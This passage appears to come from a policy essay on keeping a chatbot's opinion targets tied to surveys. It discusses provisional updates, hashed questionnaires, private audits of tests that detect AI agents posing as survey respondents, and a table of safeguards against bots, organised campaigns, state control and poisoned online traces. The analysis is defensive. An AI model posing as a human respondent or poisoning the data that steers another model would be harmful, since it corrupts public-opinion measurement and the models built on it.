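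The drawback of updating slowly is that users get a model that reflects old opinions. One compromise is to treat fast updates as provisional. Nowcasts or online polls could move the target within a narrow range around the last confirmed value, and the adjustment would expire unless a random sample supported it by a certain date. Small, real changes would reach the AI quickly, while large ones would have to wait for confirmation. This suits most questions about religion and family, where opinion usually changes slowly. But after a war or a revolution, the target might be badly out of date when people most wanted it to be current.

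### Secret questions and public accountability

If a developer publishes the survey questions, the tests for fake respondents and the formula for updating the target, a manipulator can plan around them. But keeping all of this secret means the public can't tell whether a change in the chatbot came from public opinion, a mistake or the developer's own preferences.

Both sides of the panel dispute have faced this choice. Prolific keeps its detection tool private, and Westwood withholds the scripts that submit his agent's answers. Both reasonably fear helping fraudsters, but readers have to take part of each claim on trust. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* calls for transparency rules that balance open science against the need to resist attackers.

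Making secrecy temporary would remove part of the conflict. Before fieldwork, a developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the questionnaire, a short code calculated from the file that would change if anyone altered a word. After fieldwork, the developer would release the questionnaire, and anyone could check it against the code. The updating rule, the caps and the fixed limits could be public from the start, because knowing them doesn't help a manipulator get past them.

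Tests for AI agents are more difficult, since publishing them after one wave makes them less useful in the next. Independent auditors could examine them in private, along with any answers the developer discarded. Checking the discarded answers matters because someone who can throw out suspicious answers can also throw out unwelcome ones, as the World Bank's treatment of Azerbaijan illustrates. The public would still have to trust the auditors, but it would no longer depend entirely on the developer.

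### Safeguards against the four routes

The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence above. "State control" includes fear as well as official restrictions.

| Safeguard | Organised response campaigns | Bots and paid impostors | State control of surveys | Poisoned online traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling from address lists | Strong if most people respond | Strong, unless the fieldwork company invents answers | Weak | None |
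| Identity and device checks | Weak, because members are real | Moderate | None; may increase fear | Moderate, if the platform applies them |
| Rotating or unpublished questions and tests | Moderate against scripts, weak against general instructions | Strong for AI tests while they stay secret | None where officials approve questions | Moderate, if nobody knows which traces count |
| Payments for truthful answers | Weak | Weak | Weak | None |
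| Comparison with an independent survey | Strong against large shifts if the other sample is random | Strong against large shifts if the other sample is random | Weak if the same state controls both | Strong against large shifts, once a survey is available |
| Cap on each update | Delays the effect | Delays the effect | Delays the effect | Delays the effect, but not for long if updates are frequent |
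| Dated records | Allow repair after discovery | Allow repair after discovery | Little help without an honest earlier survey | Allow repair after discovery |
| Fixed limits on survey influence | Limit the damage | Limit the damage | Limit the damage | Limit the damage |
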